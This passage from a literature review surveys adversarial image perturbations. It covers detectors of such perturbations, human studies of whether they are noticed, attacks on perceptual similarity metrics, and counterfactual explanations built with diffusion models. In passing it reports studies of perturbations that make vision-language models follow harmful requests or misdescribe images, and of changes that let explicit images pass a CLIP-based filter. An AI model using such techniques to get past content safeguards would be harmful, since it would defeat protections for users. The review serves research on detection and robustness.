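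In *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019) let the side hiding a message and the side detecting it respond to each other repeatedly. In each round, they selected the hidden-message images that were hardest for the best detector so far. This raised the error rate of a neural-network detector from 7% to 20%, and that of another detector, which the method had not targeted, from 10% to 23%. The hiding side kept an advantage, but both detectors still did far better than guessing, which would give an error rate of 50%.

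These figures may not apply to adversarial perturbations. Hiding a message requires enough changes to encode it, and those changes vary with the message. An adversarial perturbation only has to change the label, so it can leave more of the image unchanged. But its changes have to follow the classifier's gradient to some extent, which may leave a pattern that hidden messages don't have.

Defenders can also prepare for attacks they have not seen. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that attacks based on generative models spread noise unevenly across the picture, which lets them evade earlier detectors. It proposes training a detector on a wide range of artificial noise, some of it confined to sparse masks. The paper reports good detection of several kinds of unseen attack, but its claim that the method covers any unseen attack is too strong, because an attacker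 could optimise against the finished detector.

*ForensicsSAM* (2025), a system for finding forged regions in images, includes a small network trained to flag adversarial images. The network's features for clean and adversarial images were mixed together before training but formed separate groups afterwards.

### Looking for unusual frequencies

Many recent detectors use the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The idea is that a perturbation changes the balance between low and high frequencies.

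Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, gets at fine detail without a Fourier transform. The detector calculates a single number,

$$T(x) = \frac{\text{sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels}}{\text{sum of squared pixel values}},$$

using a more accurate estimate of the differences than simple subtraction. On a photograph of peppers, with a limit of 16 grey levels, a one-step gradient attack raised $T$ to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value. Projected gradient descent roughly doubled it. A smooth wave with the same largest change moved it by less than 1%.

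The smooth wave is the most relevant result for perceptual constraints because it suggests that an attack's effect on $T$ could depend on which perceptual measure it uses. Random changes of plus or minus 16 levels produce squared differences more than 2,000 times as large as those from a wave this broad. The lighting-like changes in *Demiguise Attack* would probably have little effect on $T$, while Luo and colleagues' low-frequency penalty favours fine patterns, which could raise $T$ considerably.

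One photograph can't show how often the detector would flag clean pictures, and an untouched picture of gravel may well have a higher $T$ than the altered peppers. Corbino also notes that an attacker could keep $T$ close to normal by accepting a lower success rate or larger changes.

*FeatureLens* provides much broader evidence. Its detector combines 51 measurements of frequency, edges and texture, and it was at least 97.8% accurate when the training and test attacks matched. When they differed, accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%. Perturbation size does affect detection when the kind of attack stays the same. In a separate test on perturbations meant to make a vision-language model obey harmful requests, accuracy rose from 86.8% when changes were limited to 16 grey levels to 94.8% when the limit was 64.

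*FeatureLens* starts from the view that perturbations add high-frequency energy, whereas *DE-FIVE* (2026), which detects malicious images sent to vision-language models, starts from the view that they usually reduce it. Both can be right about different attacks. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, found both effects in networks that sharpen low-resolution pictures. The attack was part of the sharpening network, so its output looked good but misled a classifier. High-frequency power rose sharply in the outputs of two attacked networks, EDSR and SwinIR, but mostly fell in those of a third, SRCNN.

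The difference had a large effect on Reid and colleagues' detector, which uses the average power at each of 256 frequencies. After training on EDSR and SwinIR, it labelled every attacked SRCNN picture as clean, and its accuracy was 50.0%. When they added SRCNN to the training set, accuracy on SRCNN pictures rose to 85.6%, and the detector still did well on EDSR and SwinIR.

Routine resizing and compression also alter these statistics, which further complicates detection. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) designed perturbations to survive such processing and confined them to a strip along the bottom of the image. These perturbations lowered the AUC of a detector of AI-generated images from 0.996 to 0.705.

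## Whether people notice the changes

A perturbation that no detector catches may still be obvious to a person. Papers on perceptual attacks often report similarity scores instead of checking whether people notice the changes. *DASH* reports SSIM, LPIPS and FID. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adds DISTS and TOPIQ, two more measures that compare images using a network's features, on the grounds that such features follow human judgements.

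Other recent papers make more careful claims. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 when pixel values can change by up to 8 grey levels, and 0.40 when they can change by up to 32. It presents these figures as measured distortion and doesn't call the perturbations imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average distance of 0.067 at 8 levels, slightly less than the 0.074 produced by a harmless edit, cropping two pixels and resizing the picture. Even so, some of the perturbations are visible on close inspection. Hameed and György also noticed visible perturbations in pictures with very high SSIM scores.

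### Three tasks that studies mix

The question of whether people can see a change may have several meanings. Suppose an attack gives a branch behind a bird a slight green tint. A viewer who sees the original photograph beside the altered one will find the tint quickly. Without the original, the viewer can only judge whether the branch looks natural, and a greenish branch may well look natural. In both cases the viewer can still name the bird, and could probably name it even under obvious speckle.

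Sharif and colleagues tested naming, the most lenient of these tasks. SSIM and LPIPS compare a picture with its original, so they are closest to the side-by-side task, but someone checking uploaded pictures usually has no original. An attack can look natural when seen alone and still differ plainly from the original, so good results on one task don't carry over to the others.

### Judging pictures without the originals

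*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of whether altered pictures look real when shown on their own. It tested six attacks that have no Lp limit on pixel changes, a kind that earlier papers had described as imperceptible. Three change colours. SemAdv shifts hue and saturation, cAdv recolours selected regions, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours that are realistic for what it shows. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models to redraw the picture.

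The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the team had checked by hand for signs of editing. They targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so they probably had to change the images more than they would have against an ordinary network.

Participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. They had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person who passed rated 106 pictures one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Of these pictures, 50 were real, 50 came from a single attack, and six were attention checks, such as a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Anyone who failed two of these checks was excluded. The study collected 34,600 ratings of real and adversarial pictures from 346 people.

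An ordinary significance test can't show that two sets of pictures look equally real, because a small study may miss the difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. They counted an attack as imperceptible only if the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.2 points between the average ratings. They chose 0.2 by repeatedly drawing groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments and checking how much the average rating of real pictures varied.

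| Attack | Success against the classifier | Rating of real pictures | Rating of altered pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the test. Even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance, so a lack of data can't explain the failures. NCF fooled the classifier most often and was also the easiest to spot. A seventh experiment used an attack that searches for the smallest change needed to fool a group of other networks. Its gap was 1.01, about the same as AdvPP's, but only 108 of its pictures fooled the target.

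Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments gave the real pictures lower ratings and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. When the edits were subtle, people evidently doubted the real pictures too.

As Fazlija and colleagues describe them, none of the six attacks sets a limit on SSIM or LPIPS, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice changes made by an SSIM attack or the perceptual-ball attack. It does show that an attack's design is poor evidence that people won't notice the result.

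### Automatic measures and GPT-4o

Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether automatic measures agreed with the ratings. One measure, a Fréchet distance between sets of pictures that is similar to FID, ranked NCF best, at 147, and AdvPP worst, at 1,865, although people found NCF the most obvious and AdvPP the least.

Differences in the number of pictures may explain some of this reversal. The comparison used every successful picture, about 2,700 for NCF and 241 for AdvPP, and Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small sets. The ranking of the six attacks by this distance is close to their ranking by number of pictures.

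The comparison of individual pictures avoids that problem. For each attack, the team calculated the rank correlation between people's ratings and 15 measures that compare a picture with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. A correlation of 1 means a measure puts the pictures in the same order as people, and 0 means no relation. The highest correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and less than 0.2 for each of the other four attacks. TOPIQ was the most consistent measure. SSIM had the lowest correlation for SemAdv, at 0.07.

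The low correlations may be better explained by a difference in information than by noisy ratings, because the measures compared each picture with its original, which the participants did not see. A wall repainted in another plausible colour is far from the original and still looks real. Noise could also hide a real relation, since each ACA picture got only about two ratings, but the best correlation was just 0.10 even for the AdvPP pictures, which got about ten each. The low correlations are strong evidence against using these scores to predict whether a picture looks real on its own, and weaker evidence about the side-by-side task.

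Laidlaw and colleagues got a much more favourable result for LPIPS. In an online study, they measured how perceptible seven kinds of adversarial perturbation were at several strengths, and LPIPS correlated well with people's judgements across all seven. Including several strengths makes good agreement easier, because ranking strong perturbations above weak ones raises the correlation. Fazlija and colleagues compared pictures from one attack at one setting, where the differences are subtler. LPIPS may be a reasonable guide to how strong a perturbation looks but still not guarantee that the changes to a particular picture will go unnoticed.

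GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts pictures, rated each picture alone under similar instructions. It gave positive ratings to 96% of the real pictures. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the pictures from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks, but to only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. On average it rated AdvPP's pictures +0.50, while people rated them −0.52. Using GPT-4o costs under $5 per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study, so it is a cheap way to reject obvious failures. But a good rating from it is weak evidence that people won't notice the changes, because it missed most of the subtle edits that people noticed. Newer models may do better.

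### Why a flag rate needs a false alarm rate

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, alter pictures so that commercial vision-language models describe something else. They showed participants 25 altered and 25 clean pictures in random order and asked them to label each as altered or clean. Across ten groups of users, participants flagged an average of 42% of the altered pictures when the budget was 16 grey levels and 27.4% when it was 8.

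The paper concludes that 58% of the altered pictures pass the human check at the larger budget. Participants flagged the other 42%, compared with only 2% of clean pictures. Random flagging would have produced similar rates for both, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean they did worse than chance. At the smaller budget, they flagged 6.9% of the altered pictures.

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell the pictures apart from their willingness to flag them. It assumes that every picture arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the person flags those above a personal threshold. For clean pictures, suspicion follows a normal distribution. For altered ones it follows the same curve, moved up by $d'$ standard deviations. If $H$ is the share of altered pictures flagged and $F$ the share of clean ones, then

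$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ gives the point on a standard normal curve that has the stated share below it. For the larger budget, $z(0.42) = -0.20$ and $z(0.02) = -2.05$, so $d'$ is 1.85.

| | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | $d'$ | Expected success at picking the altered picture from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 90% |
| Budget of 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 73% |
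| Random flagging | 42% | 42% | 0 | 50% |

The last column is the chance that an altered picture arouses more suspicion than a clean one. At the larger budget it is about 90%, so people could tell the pictures apart quite well but were reluctant to say so. With a threshold halfway between the two curves, the same people would flag about 82% of the altered pictures and 18% of the clean ones. These estimates are rough because they use averaged rates and assume the two curves have the same shape. Still, halving the budget clearly made the changes harder to see. The drop from 42% to 27.4% understates this effect because false alarms rose at the same time.

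In another study, Zhao, Li and colleagues compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16. Ten participants each saw ten pictures from every attack. The researchers told them that exactly half of the 40 were perturbed and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. Participants chose 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2, the study's own method.

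Everyone had to choose 20 of the 40 pictures, so the four attacks' rates had to average 50%, however visible the changes were. Replacing AnyAttack with a subtler attack would have raised the other three rates, even with the same pictures for those three. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 therefore can't show that people rarely notice its changes. There is also no false alarm rate to compare it with, because all 40 pictures were perturbed.

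The ranking is more informative, because the same L∞ budget produced perturbations that differed greatly in visibility. In the paper's main experiments, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA made larger changes on average within that budget, which probably explains part of the difference. The size of the changes can't explain all of it, because people chose SSA-CWA's pictures much less often than AnyAttack's, even though SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger.

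### Fooling the measures themselves

Another weakness of perceptual measures built from neural networks is that adversarial perturbations can fool them too. An attack that minimises LPIPS looks for changes with low scores. Some changes score low because people can hardly see them, and others because LPIPS underestimates how visible they are. Suppose two changes both fool the classifier, and people would rate their visibility at 2 and 6 out of 10. If the measure rates them at 3 and 1, the attack chooses the second, which is more visible to people.

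Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested how easily such errors arise in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*. They used the 12,227 cases from the human judgements behind LPIPS in which everyone agreed on which of two distorted copies was closer to the original patch. They then perturbed the closer copy until the measure rated the other one as closer. One attack could change every value by up to about 4 grey levels, and another could change a single pixel. The last two columns cover only cases where the measure matched the human judgement before the attack.

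| Measure | Agreement with people before the attack | Judgements flipped by small changes | Judgements flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

Before the attack, LPIPS agreed with people far more often than SSIM or L2 did, but it was easier to fool with small changes. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye and by the size of the pixel error that the perturbations were hard to see, but did not test this with new participants. A single altered pixel in a 64-by-64 patch may well be visible, though it would hardly change anyone's judgment of which copy is closer to the original.

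Similarity measures share some of their errors, so scoring an attack with a measure it did not optimise is a sensible but imperfect precaution. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered patches by slightly warping the originals to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, then added small pixel changes. In the strongest version, these patches also flipped 43% of the correct judgements by LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those by DISTS, 26% by SSIM and 12% by L2.

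All of these attacks made similar pictures score as less similar. An attack with a perceptual constraint benefits from the opposite error, where the metric assigns a low distance to a visible change. The lighting changes in *Demiguise Attack* may be a mild example of this error.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, show that such errors can be large enough for a model to rate pictures that look nothing alike as close matches. They detected sexually explicit images by comparing them with labelled pictures, then altered the explicit ones to move their features towards those of harmless ones. With changes of at most 8 grey levels, an ordinary CLIP model matched 89% of the explicit pictures to harmless ones, compared with 0.2% before the attack.

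Researchers have tried to harden these measures against attack. *R-LPIPS* (2023) is a version of LPIPS trained to resist adversarial perturbations. LipSim limits how much its network's output can change when the input changes. Croce and colleagues start from adversarially trained CLIP models. They compared these measures with DreamSim, which is accurate but not hardened, on two sets of human similarity judgments. NIGHTS concerns broad similarity, such as pose, colour and the number of objects, while BAPPS contains the distorted patches that Ghildyal and Liu used. The attack could change the reference picture by up to 4 grey levels.

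| Measure | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The robust CLIP measure performs much better on the NIGHTS dataset and loses little accuracy on clean pictures. Adversarial training even raised the clean accuracy of the same CLIP network from 87.2% to 92.3% before any fitting to human choices. This is consistent with the smoother transitions that Zaher and colleagues got from robust features.

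BAPPS is more relevant to whether people notice faint noise, and every measure still scores well below the 50% expected from guessing when attacked on it. Robust training may also make a measure less suitable for limiting an attack. The network is trained to keep its features nearly constant when pixels change by up to 4 grey levels, so the measure could assign almost no distance to noise of that size, even in a smooth sky where a person might see it.

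## Perturbations used as explanations

Someone whose loan application fails may want to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation gives them an answer, such as that the bank's program would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* because people can use it without understanding how the program works. Russell later co-wrote the perceptual-ball papers, which apply the idea to images.

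### The same search for two purposes

For a classifier $f$ and a distance $d$, a counterfactual explanation looks for the nearest input that gets a different answer:

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

This is also the definition of a minimal adversarial perturbation. To solve it, Wachter and colleagues minimise

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x,x'),$$

where $y'$ is the desired output, and raise $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Apart from which term carries the weight, this is the penalty form that attackers use. They accordingly describe an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name".

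Even so, the faint noise that turns "bird" into "plane" tells a viewer almost nothing. Wachter and colleagues give two reasons. One is that most attacks make small changes to many variables, while a person can only take in a few. As a first choice of distance, they suggest a weighted L1 norm,

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of variable $k$ from its own median. If that is £10,000 for income and 1 for the number of open loans, earning £15,000 more counts as 1.5 and having one loan fewer counts as 1. Their other reason is that adversarial pictures seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a situation that could plausibly have occurred.

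*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) explains why a search for the nearest input with another label is likely to end at an image for which the classifier has learned nothing reliable. Training pictures cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those from different classes are far apart.

An ordinary L2 perturbation may also add little beyond simpler methods. Elliott and colleagues point out that it follows the gradient if it stays within a region where the network is linear.

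### Turning a perturbation into a map

Perceptual-ball perturbations are also too faint to see, so Elliott and colleagues turn the squared changes into a saliency map with a Gaussian blur:

$$S = G_\sigma * \Big(\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} \delta_c^2\Big).$$

Here $\delta_c$ is the change in channel $c$, and $G_\sigma *$ replaces each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, with $\sigma$ setting the width in pixels. Squaring before blurring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If neighbouring pixels change by +2 and −2, their squares are both 4, so blurring the squares leaves a bright patch, while blurring the raw changes would leave nothing.

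Squaring also discards the direction of each change, so a viewer of the map learns that something about the wing matters, but not whether the wing would have to be darker, smoother or a different shape. The loan applicant, by contrast, learns that income would have to rise, and by how much.

### Scores with and without the perceptual term

In the 2021 version of their paper, Elliott and colleagues tested the maps in several ways. One of these, the weak localisation test, is the same box comparison they used to choose layers. It is called "weak" because the classifier was trained only on labels, not boxes. The result depends on how bright a pixel must be to count, and the table gives the error for the best of several thresholding rules.

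The deletion test removes pixels from the picture, starting with the most salient, and records the classifier's score for the original label. The result is the area under the curve of that score against the fraction of pixels removed. Suppose the score for "bird" falls in a straight line from 0.9 to zero. The area is 0.045 if the score reaches zero once 10% of the pixels are gone, and 0.45 if it reaches zero only when all of them are gone. A small area therefore means that influential pixels came first in the map's ranking. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Both results are averages over 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

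The pointing game uses VOC, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. A map is counted as correct if its brightest point falls on the named object. In the difficult cases, that object covers less than a quarter of the picture, and the picture also contains an object of another class.

| Test | Without the perceptual term | With the perceptual term |
|---|---|---|
| Objects missed in weak localisation | 46% | 43% |
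| Deletion, blur of 2.5 (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Insertion, blur of 2.5 (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Pointing game, all cases | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| Pointing game, difficult cases | 62.9% | 69.0% |

The perceptual term helped in every test. Multiplying the perturbation by a filtered version of the classifier's gradient, called guidance, reduced the localisation error further, to 41%. In the pointing game, the best competing method was Extremal Perturbations, which looks for the mask that has the greatest effect on the classifier's output. It scored 88.0% overall and 77.3% on the difficult cases, compared with 69.6% and 42.4% for always pointing at the centre of the picture.

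They also checked that the maps depend on what the network has learned. Starting from the output, they replaced the weights of more and more layers with random values like those in an untrained network. The bright areas spread from the relevant object to other objects and highly textured regions, and had mostly disappeared by the time only the earliest layers kept their trained weights. A method that only traced edges would have produced the same map throughout. The check rules out a method that ignores the classifier, but it covers three pictures, relies on visual inspection, and can't show that the original maps were right.

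### How much the perceptual term contributed

The localisation results looked much better in 2019, when the perceptual perturbation missed 46% of objects at its best threshold, 11 percentage points fewer than DeepFool. Elliott and colleagues later replaced DeepFool as the baseline with their own objective without the perceptual term, and the difference fell to 3 points. They also changed the blur and doubled the number of test pictures to 2,000, so the new baseline may not explain the whole drop.

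A difference of 3 points is small for a test of this size. If the two runs were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.6 points. The runs used the same pictures, so comparing them picture by picture would be more precise. The perceptual version also had an advantage, because Elliott and colleagues chose its layers using the first 1,000 of the 2,000 test pictures. Results from only the other 1,000 would be more convincing. The thresholding rule mattered about as much as the perceptual term, since the same baseline missed 50% of objects under another rule.

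The gains in deletion and insertion are larger, but both scores depend heavily on the blur.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| With the perceptual term, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| With the perceptual term, blur of 1 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| With the perceptual term, blur of 5 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Without the perceptual term, no blur | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Difference between the picture and a blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |
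| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Blurring the map improves its insertion score and worsens its deletion score, probably because scattered pixels don't form a recognisable shape when added to an empty picture, while removing them can disrupt the classifier much as an adversarial perturbation does. Elliott and colleagues report the best deletion score of any method and a joint third place for insertion, but the deletion score comes from the unblurred map and the insertion score from the map with a blur of 5. Grad-CAM, which uses a network's last internal activations, beats the blurred map on both tests with a single map.

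The fifth row is more worrying because its map highlights edges and fine texture without using the classifier, yet with a blur of 2.5 it beats the unpenalised perturbation on both tests. The perceptual map with the same blur is only 0.03 better than this simple map on each test. In 2019, Elliott and colleagues avoided these tests because edge detectors do surprisingly well on them.

The pointing game gives the best evidence for the perceptual term, but the blur applied to the maps complicates this evidence too. The blur treats everything outside the picture as zero, so on a uniformly bright map, a wide blur would leave the middle unchanged, halve the values along the edges and quarter them in the corners. Wide blurs therefore favour the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. The main results used a blur of 48 for the perceptual version and 62 for the baseline.

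In a second experiment, Elliott and colleagues limited the blur to 25. The perceptual version scored 84.8% and the baseline 78.8%, so the gap grew from 3.9 points to 6. The bias towards the centre had evidently been helping the baseline more. But enlarging the pictures by half raised the baseline from 81.2% to 86.0%, a bigger improvement than the perceptual term had brought. On the enlarged pictures, the perceptual version scored 88.2%, only 2.2 points more than the baseline.

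### Finding the object and finding the reason

Localisation and pointing tests measure only whether a map highlights the object. If a classifier recognised cows entirely by the grass around them, a map that highlighted the cow would pass both tests even though it misrepresented the classifier, and an accurate map would fail. A perceptual penalty that pushed changes towards objects for some unrelated reason would improve the scores without improving the explanations.

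Deletion and insertion measure the classifier's response, so they come closer to measuring the right thing. But they measure it on images full of holes, which are as unlike natural photographs as many adversarial images are. The score may fall partly because the holes themselves disrupt the classification.

### Whether adversarial examples count as explanations

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the shared formula makes adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two are formally equivalent but reject both reasons Wachter and colleagues gave for why only counterfactuals explain. A sparse change isn't enough for an explanation, because an attacker can often change a label by altering one visible pixel, which explains nothing. Adversarial images are also possible in the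 real world, since people have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras and still fooled classifiers.

Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the variables mean. A loan applicant understands "income", but the redness of a single pixel has no such meaning. They argue that an explanation of an image classifier would have to refer to hidden neurons that people can interpret. In their invented example, a picture is labeled "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and with an activation of 0.87 the label would have been "car". Few neurons are this easy to interpret, and Browne and Swift mention one that responds to cats and foxes but also to cars.

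The perceptual-ball method uses hidden layers without working out what any neuron responds to, so it doesn't meet this demand. A saliency map does avoid part of the objection, because a viewer can recognise a highlighted wing even if no single pixel in it means anything.

Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples and counterfactuals are different, because a classifier that is always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. One could still find the picture of a 9 that is closest to a given 3, but nobody could fool the classifier. Freiesleben therefore defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong, and a counterfactual as the closest input with a different label, whether that label is right or wrong.

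Closeness matters because an unnecessary change can mislead. If a higher salary is enough to get the loan, an alternative that also makes the applicant a man would wrongly suggest that gender played a part. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* is less strict. It counts any image that changes the classification as a counterfactual explanation and uses closeness only to judge how good the explanation is.

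A perceptual-ball perturbation is usually adversarial by Freiesleben's definitions, because the classifier mislabels the perturbed image, for example by labeling a bird as a plane. It is a counterfactual only if no image closer to the original changes the label. The search doesn't guarantee this, because it targets a margin of −2, well past the decision boundary, and may stop at a local optimum. The perturbation can therefore include changes that weren't needed to change the label.

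The mathematical overlap between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples extends beyond images. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on the distance between the methods' solutions and check these bounds on real data.

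The main question about perceptual constraints is whether a better distance measure would make the search produce explanations instead of attacks. Freiesleben considers distances based on a network's later features promising but has two doubts. The features may not have clear meanings, which would make distances between them hard to justify. Many adversarial images also look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that matches human judgement should put them close to the originals, and the search will keep finding them. On this view, the problem is the classifier, which has not learned the concepts people use.

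Elliott and colleagues' results support the second doubt. Their feature penalty made the perturbations larger and often moved them onto the object, but the pictures still looked unchanged and the classifier still mislabeled them. If a classifier responds to patterns that people can't see, a faithful explanation has to include those patterns, and a method that removes them makes the classifier look more sensible than it is.

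### Keeping the altered picture realistic

Most recent work on visual counterfactuals aims for changes that people can see and interpret. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lists three requirements: the label must change, the picture must stay close to the original, and the result must be plausible. Adversarial images often meet the first two but not the third. A generative model can make the result plausible by restricting the search to realistic pictures.

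Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to use a diffusion model for this. Their method, DiME, adds a moderate amount of noise to a photograph and removes it in 60 steps. At each step it follows the gradient of

$$\lambda_c L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}},$$

where the first term favours the new label and the second is a perceptual loss that keeps the result close to the original. The classifier has only learned from clean pictures, so before each step DiME removes all the remaining noise to give it one. This takes 60 runs of the diffusion model at the start, then 59, and so on, or about 1,800 for a single explanation. The effort is worthwhile: in a small test, showing the classifier the noisy picture instead cut the share of changed labels from 97.9% to 19.7%.

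On small photographs of faces, DiME changed the label for "smiling" 97.6% of the time, with an FID of 3.17. An earlier method, DiVE, changed the label only 44.6% of the time, with an FID of 29.4. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiVE for longer, it changed the label 92.0% of the time, but its FID rose to 36.8.

They also found a flaw in a common way of scoring these methods, which counts how many other facial attributes change and treats fewer as better. If a classifier has learned to associate smiling with make-up, a good explanation should change both, but it would score worse for doing so. Their alternative, Correlation Difference, compares the attributes that change together in the explanations with those that occur together in the dataset's labels. On this measure, where lower is better, DiME's advantage over DiVE nearly vanished, at 2.30 to 2.36. However, a classifier may not use a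 correlation that exists in the data, and a faithful explanation would then score badly.

### Whose features the picture shows

Faces with two possible labels are an easy case. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, worked with ImageNet and found that a diffusion model was not enough to prevent adversarial changes. With an ordinary classifier guiding it, the picture hardly changed, yet the label did. They therefore brought in a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and allowed its gradient to turn the search by up to 30 degrees. When the two gradients differ by more than that, the direction is

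$$u = \cos(30^\circ)\,v + \sin(30^\circ)\,w,$$

where $v$ is the direction of the ordinary classifier's gradient and $w$ is the part of the robust classifier's gradient at right angles to it, both scaled to length 1. A small step in this direction still raises the ordinary classifier's confidence in the new label.

The classifier under study contributes three quarters of the direction's squared length. But that classifier alone produced hardly any visible change, so much of what a viewer sees may come from the robust one. If the explanation adds stripes to a horse, the stripes could be a feature that only the robust classifier depends on.

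The paper's numerical comparison doesn't address this, because it explains a robust classifier directly, without a second classifier. The table compares the method with an attack constrained by an Lp budget ($p = 1.5$) and with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method adapted for the purpose. Twenty people judged the images.

| | Augustin and colleagues | Attack with an Lp budget | Blended Diffusion |
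|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Change judged meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Picture judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Change judged subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

People found the new method's changes the most meaningful, but considered only about a third of its pictures realistic. Blended Diffusion had the highest share of realistic pictures despite having the worst FID. Augustin and colleagues point out that a picture could count as realistic without showing the new class.

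In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) do not use the robust classifier. They use a saliency method to find the region to change, remove parts of the attack's gradient, and use a diffusion model to make the result realistic. This avoids borrowing features from another classifier, but the saliency method partly determines where the explanation can appear.

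### Faster methods with masks

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still uses a perceptual loss, but combines it with masks built from the classifier's gradient and stops as soon as the new label is likely enough. It produced 1,000 explanations of small face pictures in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each. That is around three times as fast as MaskDiME, a method from the same team that also moves its mask during the search.

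*FiRe* also describes two related methods. ACE starts with an ordinary adversarial search and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful, while RCSB confines the changes to selected regions.

The second paper, *CLEAR* (2026) by Zeng, Guo and colleagues, addresses the conflict between a generator that pulls towards natural pictures and a classifier that pulls towards a new label. The method splits the classifier's pull into a part along the generator's direction and a part at right angles to it. If the first part opposes the generator's pull, the method weakens it in proportion to the conflict, removing half of it when the cosine between the two pulls is −0.25 and all of it at −0.5 or below.

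The table gives their comparison on larger face images, again for smiling. DiME's FID is much worse here than in the DiME paper, which used a different version of the dataset.

| Method | FID | Labels changed | Face similarity | Correlation Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 97.0% | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| ACE, L2 penalty | 6.93 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 2.21 |
| ACE, L1 penalty | 3.21 | 95.0% | 0.89 | 2.61 |
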